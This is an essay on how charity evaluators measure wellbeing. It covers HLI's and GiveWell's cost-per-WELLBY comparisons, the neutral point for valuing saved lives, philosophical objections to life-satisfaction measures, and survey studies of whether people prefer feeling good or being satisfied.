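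The differences across charities in general are larger still. Plant and colleagues collected 24 evaluations by four groups of researchers, and the 19 charities they plotted ranged from $9 to $8,691 per WELLBY. Switching between happiness and life satisfaction is unlikely to close a gap that large, but it could reorder charities with similar costs per WELLBY, such as StrongMinds at $25 and EarthEnable, which installs better floors in poor homes, at $34.

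### Objections to measuring wellbeing at all

Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, discussed HLI's approach on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell's approach*). He welcomed subjective wellbeing as one more angle on a programme, but called the measures "squishier" than a count of deaths. He also said that some donors may not see raising these scores as one of their goals. He guessed that StrongMinds is one to two times as cost-effective as cash, though some of his colleagues would have doubled that.

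Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that a trial needs far more people to detect a change in wellbeing than a change in malaria. Wellbeing depends on income, health, relationships and much else, so the effect of preventing one bout of malaria soon becomes hard to distinguish from the other influences.

Replying for HLI in *HLI's work is discussed on the 80k podcast*, Plant (2023) pointed out that people are more willing to answer questions about their wellbeing than about their income. He also said that measuring an outcome at the end of the causal chain saves researchers from having to trace every step. If an education programme changes someone's life in ten ways, a wellbeing question measures their combined effect.

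On Wiblin's point, the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) distinguishes noise from bias. The errors in a noisy measure average out in a large sample, but a biased measure stays wrong however many people answer. With little data, it can be sensible to prefer a less noisy measure even if it is slightly biased. In HLI's example, a trial of 20,000 people finds that a programme cheaply doubles incomes, while a trial of 100 people finds that the same programme has a slightly negative, very uncertain effect on wellbeing. HLI would mostly trust the income result, but only because other research has shown that income raises wellbeing.

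This is a good answer about noise, but it helps less with the choice between feelings and life satisfaction, because either could be the standard for judging the other biased. HLI's reply to the point about donors' values has a similar gap. HLI says that a view on which people's experience of life didn't matter at all would be "a pretty wild view of wellbeing". That is reasonable, but a donor can care about how people feel and still doubt that a life satisfaction score measures it.

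The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) is reluctant to make adjustments like GiveWell's deductions without evidence about their size, because several guesses multiplied together can determine the result. Hassenfeld admits he has little idea whether the adjustment for people trying to please the interviewer should be 10 or 90 per cent. But making no deduction is also a guess, and HLI's own estimate has since fallen to GiveWell's level.

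### Saving lives and the neutral point

Therapy and cash both improve lives. Comparing them with a charity that prevents deaths requires one more number, the neutral point, which is the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The usual calculation is

value of saving a life = (wellbeing score − neutral point) × years gained

Wiblin illustrated this with a neutral point of 3 out of 10, which he described as a typical answer when people are asked for theirs. Someone who would live at 4 is one point above neutral. Saving that person's life is then worth the same as raising someone else's score by one point for the same number of years. Saving someone who would live at 5 is worth twice as much.

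With a neutral point of 0, saving the life at 4 is worth four one-point gains and saving the life at 5 is worth five. Lowering the neutral point makes saving any life more valuable, but the proportional increase is largest for people with low scores. Moving it from 3 to 0 makes saving the life at 4 four times as valuable and saving the life at 5 two and a half times as valuable.

The choice of neutral point greatly affects comparisons between real charities. For the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, HLI assumed in 2022 that preventing a death costs $3,000 and gives someone 50 more years at an average satisfaction of 4.95. GiveWell uses a neutral point of 0.5, which gives 4.45 × 50, or about 223 WELLBYs per life, and 74 per $1,000. Sparing relatives grief and raising incomes add about 6 more per $1,000. With a neutral point of 3, the total falls from about 80 to 39, just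 below the 40 that HLI now estimates for StrongMinds, which provides therapy. On these figures, a donor would choose bed nets if they set the neutral point below about 2.9, and therapy if they set it higher.

Hassenfeld objected that this reasoning implies that a very high proportion of people in poor countries would choose to die rather than go on living. He found this so counterintuitive that he wanted to hear from the people themselves before accepting it. Wiblin agreed that people almost everywhere, including the very poor, say they want to go on living. He suspected they would change their scores if an interviewer told them that a 2 meant they would rather not be alive.

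The objection conflates having a bad life with not wanting to live. A score below the neutral point means that a life is bad for the person living it, but that person may still want to live for the sake of their children, or because they expect things to improve. Asking people whether their lives are good for them, as Hassenfeld suggests, is still the right test. If most people who score 2 sincerely say yes, a neutral point of 3 is too high.

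HLI replied that the right neutral point is not obvious, that hardly anyone had studied it, and that donors should decide for themselves. It calculated that the cost-effectiveness of bed nets varies about tenfold across the range of reasonable philosophical views, and pointed out that GiveWell's assumptions lie at the end most favourable to saving lives. The neutral point accounts for only part of this variation, because the views also differ on how bad death is.

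The wording of a scale can help locate the neutral point. On the Cantril ladder, 0 is the worst possible life, and nothing in the question implies that a life has to be that bad before it stops being worth having. Using 0 as the neutral point means assuming that no life can be bad overall. A scale from very bad to very good, like the slider in Killingsworth's phone app, is more informative because it must include a point that is neither, which would naturally be the middle. Net affect also has a natural zero, where good and bad feelings balance.

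Neither zero is entirely reliable. Some people may treat the middle of a slider as a poor mark, like 50 per cent in an exam, and rate a neutral moment above it. The zero of net affect depends on assuming that one point of worry cancels one point of enjoyment. The midpoint also cannot simply be used as the neutral point for life satisfaction. If 5 were neutral, the average life in HLI's calculation, at 4.95, would be slightly bad, and saving it would count as a small loss.

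The choice of measure can also change whose lives seem most valuable to save. In the German diary study, life satisfaction was 7.1 for employed people and 4.6 for the long-term unemployed. With a neutral point of 3, a year of life for an employed person would count about two and a half times as much as a year for an unemployed person. Net affect was almost identical in the two groups, so on that measure a year would count about the same for both.

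## Arguments over which measure should count

Whether an unemployed person's year is worth less than an employed person's depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers mostly follow Derek Parfit in sorting the answers into three kinds: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, so they should want to measure feelings, ideally as they happen. Desire theorists hold that wellbeing is getting what one wants. Evaluative questions suit them better, because people rating their lives can consider all the things they want, including those that don't affect their mood. Objective list theorists think that several things, such as knowledge, love and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Neither measure fully captures such a list. The philosopher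 L.W. Sumner gives the example of someone who is satisfied with life only because they don't know their partner is unfaithful. This person could score highly on both measures, but anyone with love or knowledge on their list would say the scores are too high. Many desire theorists would agree, because the person wants a faithful partner and doesn't have one.

Supporters of life satisfaction often conflate two claims. The first is that wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life. The second is that a satisfaction score usefully indicates something else that matters, such as happiness. Researchers can test the second claim by checking how closely the scores track that other thing, but no survey can settle the first. Plant accepts the second claim but objects to the first.

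### Plant's objections to life satisfaction

In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please*, Plant (2025) begins by asking why being satisfied with one's life would be good for a person. If it were good because it feels pleasant, every other pleasure should count too, and the theory would become hedonism. The remaining explanation, which Sumner also gives, is subjectivism, the view that each person is the authority on what makes their own life go well.

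Plant then argues that this is really a desire theory. He uses a case of Parfit's, in which someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you crave another dose every morning, and you always have one available. If every fulfilled desire improved your life, becoming addicted would be good for you. A desire theory can avoid this result by counting only global desires, which are desires about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. Few people want a life of addiction, however easily they could satisfy the craving. Plant claims that people judge their lives by comparing how things are going with how they want them to go overall. If he is right, being satisfied with one's life is the same as having one's global desires met.

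The philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguished desire theories from life satisfaction theories by saying that desire theories require you to get what you want, while life satisfaction theories require only that you think you are getting it. Plant replies that some desire theorists also require only the belief, and that Sumner's life satisfaction theory requires more, since Sumner denies that the deceived partner is doing well.

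The classification is still open to some doubt. Plant himself describes a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't stop believing that his actions are wrong, though he would like to. This man may judge his life by a standard he doesn't want to hold, which suggests that judging a life differs from wanting it to go a certain way. But the classification matters little, because Plant's two objections apply to both theories.

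Plant calls one objection whimsicality. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters in your life is having studied some philosophy, which you have. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. If your own judgement settles how well your life is going, your wellbeing has fallen overnight from the maximum to the minimum, although only your opinion has changed. You could restore it by changing your mind again, without finding a better job or falling in love.

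A defender can answer that people can't make themselves sincerely believe that their lives are perfect, just as they can't become cheerful by deciding to be. Plant thinks that requiring sincerity undermines the theory. The man from the religious family sincerely judges that his life is going badly, and it seems odd to call him the authority on his wellbeing when he has no control over that judgement. A sincere judgement can also rest on an absurd standard, as when someone thinks their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France.

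The sincerity requirement seems to answer the charge that perfect wellbeing would take no effort. Whether a change of opinion can by itself make a life better or worse is still open to question, but the idea is less absurd than Plant suggests. A woman who stops minding that she never became a concert pianist has changed only her opinion, and many people would say her life has improved. A hedonist would reply that it has improved only because she feels better.

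The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that infants, most animals and some people with cognitive disabilities cannot form a view of their lives as a whole. If wellbeing consists in such a view, nothing can be good or bad for them. Plant imagines an owner who sets his dog on fire to keep warm. The dog howls but doesn't judge that its life is going worse, so the theory implies that it is no worse off.

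One reply is to ask how the dog would judge its life if it could. But a dog able to judge its life would have a different point of view from the real dog, and the same question could be asked about Mount Everest, which has no wellbeing. Another reply is to count feelings for every creature that has them, and also life satisfaction for those who can judge their lives. This gives the right answer about the dog, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that some things are good or bad for a creature whatever it thinks of them, which subjectivists deny. They must also accept that a satisfaction score is incomplete even for adults.

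When Plant used the dog example on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg replied that life satisfaction needn't be the fundamental thing people care about, since they value many things, including their pets' welfare, and a life evaluation somehow combines them. This is the best reply to both objections, because it treats the judgement only as a useful indicator of wellbeing, not as what wellbeing consists in. On this view, burning the dog is bad because it hurts the dog, and suddenly wanting to be king changes a person's score but not necessarily how well their life is going.

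Greenberg's reply requires the indicator to be accurate. Haybron doubts that people have any settled way of adding up the good and bad things in their lives, and expects their overall judgements to be largely arbitrary. Plant points out that a subjectivist can accept this, because on that view people may judge their lives however they like. But it is a problem for Greenberg, because arbitrary weights make a score a worse measure of the health, friendship, freedom and other things it is supposed to combine.

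### Feelings against people's own standards

Dolan, Kudrna and Testoni (2017), in *Definition and measures of subjective wellbeing*, argue that experience should be the ultimate standard. Their main reason is that people who rate their lives tend to neglect how long their feelings lasted, even though someone who is happy all day is happier than someone who is happy for one moment of it. They also argue that people "experience their life always, but only evaluate it sometimes," and that life ratings can hide large swings in mood, such as those of people with bipolar disorder.

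Besides pleasure and pain, Dolan's version of hedonism includes feelings of purpose, such as the sense that what one is doing is worthwhile, and feelings of pointlessness, such as boredom. The tired trainee surgeon might therefore score higher on Dolan's measure than on one that covers only enjoyment and stress.

Tricia (2017), in *If you want to know how happy we are, ask often*, a post for the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, explains what this could mean for policy. Having a job matters much more to life satisfaction than taking part in music or sport, but the order reverses when researchers ask people how they feel during the day. She also reports that young people in and out of work were equally happy while doing the same activity. But in the German diaries the long-term unemployed enjoyed nearly everything less, so her finding may not apply to older people or those who have been out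 of work for years.

The argument from time is less decisive than it sounds. A person may think about their marriage as a whole only once a year, but their conclusion is still about the whole year. Dolan and his co-authors give good reasons to think that life ratings are poor records of feelings. This is a problem for anyone who uses the ratings as an indicator of happiness, but not for someone who thinks people may reasonably judge their lives by other things.

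The main argument for evaluation is that it lets people assess their lives by what they themselves consider important. Andrew Clark and his co-authors, whom Plant quotes, call life satisfaction "democratic" for this reason. Haybron gives the example of a chronically gloomy philosopher who is satisfied with life because their work seems worthwhile and matters more to them than pleasure. A hedonist has to say that this philosopher's life is going badly, whatever the philosopher thinks.

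Kahneman, who helped develop the day reconstruction method, came to think that most people don't want what it measures. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why people don't spend more time with their friends if they enjoy it so much. Kahneman answered that people don't maximise happiness in that sense, and "want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives". He said this was one of the reasons he left happiness research. Conversable Economist's *Daniel Kahneman People Don't Want to Be Happy* (2019) quotes him making the same point to *Haaretz*. Still, he has described his view as a hybrid in which both kinds of wellbeing count, because a measure of wellbeing has to respond to what people want.

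Kahneman's observation supports using life satisfaction only if getting what you want is good for you. Hedonists deny this, and even desire theorists, who accept it, might hesitate, because someone who wants to be an architect wants to design buildings, not to report a high score in a survey. According to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be*, Kahneman also thought that satisfaction depends mostly on comparisons. If people are comparing themselves with their neighbours, the standards they apply are less their own than the word "democratic" implies.

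Schimmack (2025), in *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, argues that feelings and life satisfaction are rival definitions of a good life, and that psychologists have been wrong to treat them as parts of one thing called subjective wellbeing. He imagines two people with these scores:

| | Good feelings | Bad feelings | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Person B | 8 | 2 | 6 |

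A hedonist would say B is better off, with a balance of +6 against 0, while a subjectivist would say A is. Schimmack argues that neither is making a measurement error that better data would correct. When people's satisfaction differs from their feelings, the difference may show that they care about something besides how they feel. In an earlier book with the psychologist Ed Diener and others, Schimmack treated life satisfaction as the ultimate measure, but he now thinks that no single definition is correct and that researchers should keep the two measures separate. This is a fair criticism of pooled figures such as the Happier Lives Institute's main ratio for therapy.

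### What people say and choose

Plant told Greenberg that people mostly care about how good or bad they feel. In Greenberg's own surveys, many people say they value feeling happy for its own sake, but they choose believing the truth, making their own choices and not harming others about as often, or more often. Plant suspected that people value truth as a means to other things. Greenberg thought the survey answers would be more convincing if people were willing to give up some happiness for truth, and Plant agreed. Several researchers have studied such trade-offs, though more often with income, health and careers than with truth.

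Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier*, asked people to choose between two options and to predict which would give them higher wellbeing. In one pair, a job paying $80,000 left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and a job paying $140,000 left time for six. People chose the option they expected to give them higher wellbeing 83 per cent of the time, though the figure ranged from under 50 to over 95 per cent depending on the scenario, the sample and the wording.

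That seems to show that people mostly want wellbeing, but someone who wants the money for other reasons may also assume that it will make them happier. So Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy*, stated the level of wellbeing in each option. They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between pairs such as feeling satisfied with your life but not having enough money to get by, or having enough money but not feeling satisfied. Other pairs replaced satisfaction with happiness or a sense of worthwhileness, and money with health, family, career or education.

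About three fifths of the answers favoured the life with higher wellbeing, and about two thirds did when the descriptions were longer. The answers depended heavily on what people would have to give up for wellbeing. Among British respondents who read the short descriptions, 77 per cent chose satisfaction over career success, but only 31 per cent chose it over good health. Most people did not consistently put wellbeing first. In the short versions, well under a fifth chose the higher-wellbeing life in all five of their pairs, except when the pairs were about happiness.

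People chose happiness over the alternatives more often than they chose satisfaction, by about 7 percentage points in Britain and 5 in the United States. Adler and colleagues conclude that people prefer feeling good to being satisfied with life. The design supports this only indirectly, because each person saw pairs about just one kind of wellbeing, so nobody had to choose between a life like the barman's and one like the surgeon's. The short descriptions also said "You feel satisfied", which sounds more like a mood than a judgement of one's life.

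A study of real decisions supports evaluative measures instead. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data*, surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they hoped to train. The students also predicted their wellbeing in each programme and rated its features, such as prestige. Predicted life satisfaction and ladder scores implied trade-offs between these features that were closer to those in the students' rankings than predicted happiness did, even when the researchers added up happiness over time.

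Dolan and colleagues complain that most studies comparing the two measures make feelings look trivial by setting a brief snapshot of them, rather than their total over time, against an evaluation of a whole life. They also object that the studies that did account for duration covered only positive feelings, leaving out negative ones and the sense of purpose.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the conflict. Adler and colleagues point out that the 2012 study asked which option would make people "more satisfied with life, all things considered". Some people may have read this as "Which do you prefer?", in which case their answers would match their choices almost automatically. Asking students to place a hospital programme on a ladder of possible lives could have the same effect.

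Preferences also depend on who is answering. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happy lives and healthy ones. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives, and healthier people the healthy ones. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97 per cent of participants would ideally be happy rather than unhappy, but that people in rich Western countries wanted the highest levels of happiness. British and American answers are therefore an uncertain guide to what recipients of therapy or cash in Uganda want. However, a version of the 2012 study with low-income South Africans found similar agreement between choice and predicted wellbeing, at 84 to 90 per cent.

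Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina (2022), in *Not More than a Feeling*, tested what people mean by the word "happy". In one of their stories, a physicist called John spends four years failing to prove his hypotheses. He feels good almost every day because he enjoys the work, but he is dissatisfied with his life. In the second of their two studies, which had 402 participants, people rated his happiness at 5.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the story said that he was satisfied with his life but felt bad most of the time, the rating was 3.23. In ordinary English, then, someone who usually feels good but is dissatisfied with their life is happy, and someone who is satisfied but usually feels bad probably isn't.

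The participants had trouble believing that John was dissatisfied. In the first study, 32 per cent of those who read that he felt good but was dissatisfied said afterwards that he was satisfied. In the second, the cheerful, dissatisfied John was rated 3.86 for satisfaction, only slightly below the miserable, satisfied John at 4.26. The happiness ratings may therefore understate how much dissatisfaction would count against happiness if participants registered it. In the first study, though, the gap in happiness ratings remained when Reuter and colleagues analysed only participants who had remembered the story correctly.

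How much this evidence matters to questions of value depends on one's theory of wellbeing. For a desire theorist, what people want bears directly on what is good for them, and the results for health suggest that neither feelings nor satisfaction is all they want. A hedonist can accept every result and say that people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them. The story about John shows only how people use the word "happy", and someone can agree that he is happy but think his life is going badly. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos say they disagree among themselves about whether policymakers should follow public preferences at all.

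### Choosing while unsure

A donor who finds both hedonism and subjectivism plausible could ask charities to report feelings and life satisfaction separately, as Schimmack recommends for research. This keeps both results visible, and it needn't be very expensive, because a few good diary studies may be enough, as Tricia suggests. But if one charity does better on feelings and another on satisfaction, the donor still has to choose between them, and Schimmack admits it is unclear how to interpret such conflicts.

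The donor could instead combine the scores, giving each a weight that reflects how likely they think each theory is to be right:

combined score = p × feelings score + (1 − p) × life satisfaction score

where p is the donor's confidence that feelings are what matter. The difficulty is that the two scores have no common unit. Take Schimmack's two people and a donor who is evenly split, so that p is 0.5. If the feelings score is simply good feelings minus bad, A gets 4.5 and B gets 6, so B is better off. But that balance can run from −10 to +10, twice the length of the satisfaction scale. Converted to a scale from 0 to 10, A's balance becomes 5 and B's becomes 8, and the two people tie at 7. A donor who was 55 per cent confident in life satisfaction would now put A ahead, but on the original scale would still favour B. Nothing in either theory says which scale is right.

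A simpler approach is to prefer options that do well on both measures. The Happier Lives Institute estimates that group therapy beats cash whether one uses therapy's trial results for happiness or for life satisfaction, so a donor who accepts those estimates can choose therapy without deciding which measure should count. But a programme that finds people jobs might greatly raise their life satisfaction and leave their daily feelings unchanged. A donor who insisted on gains in both would reject it in favour of one that did a little for each, even if they were fairly sure that life satisfaction was what mattered. They would also tend to favour the few programmes that researchers have tested on both measures, and might miss better ones that haven't been tested that way.
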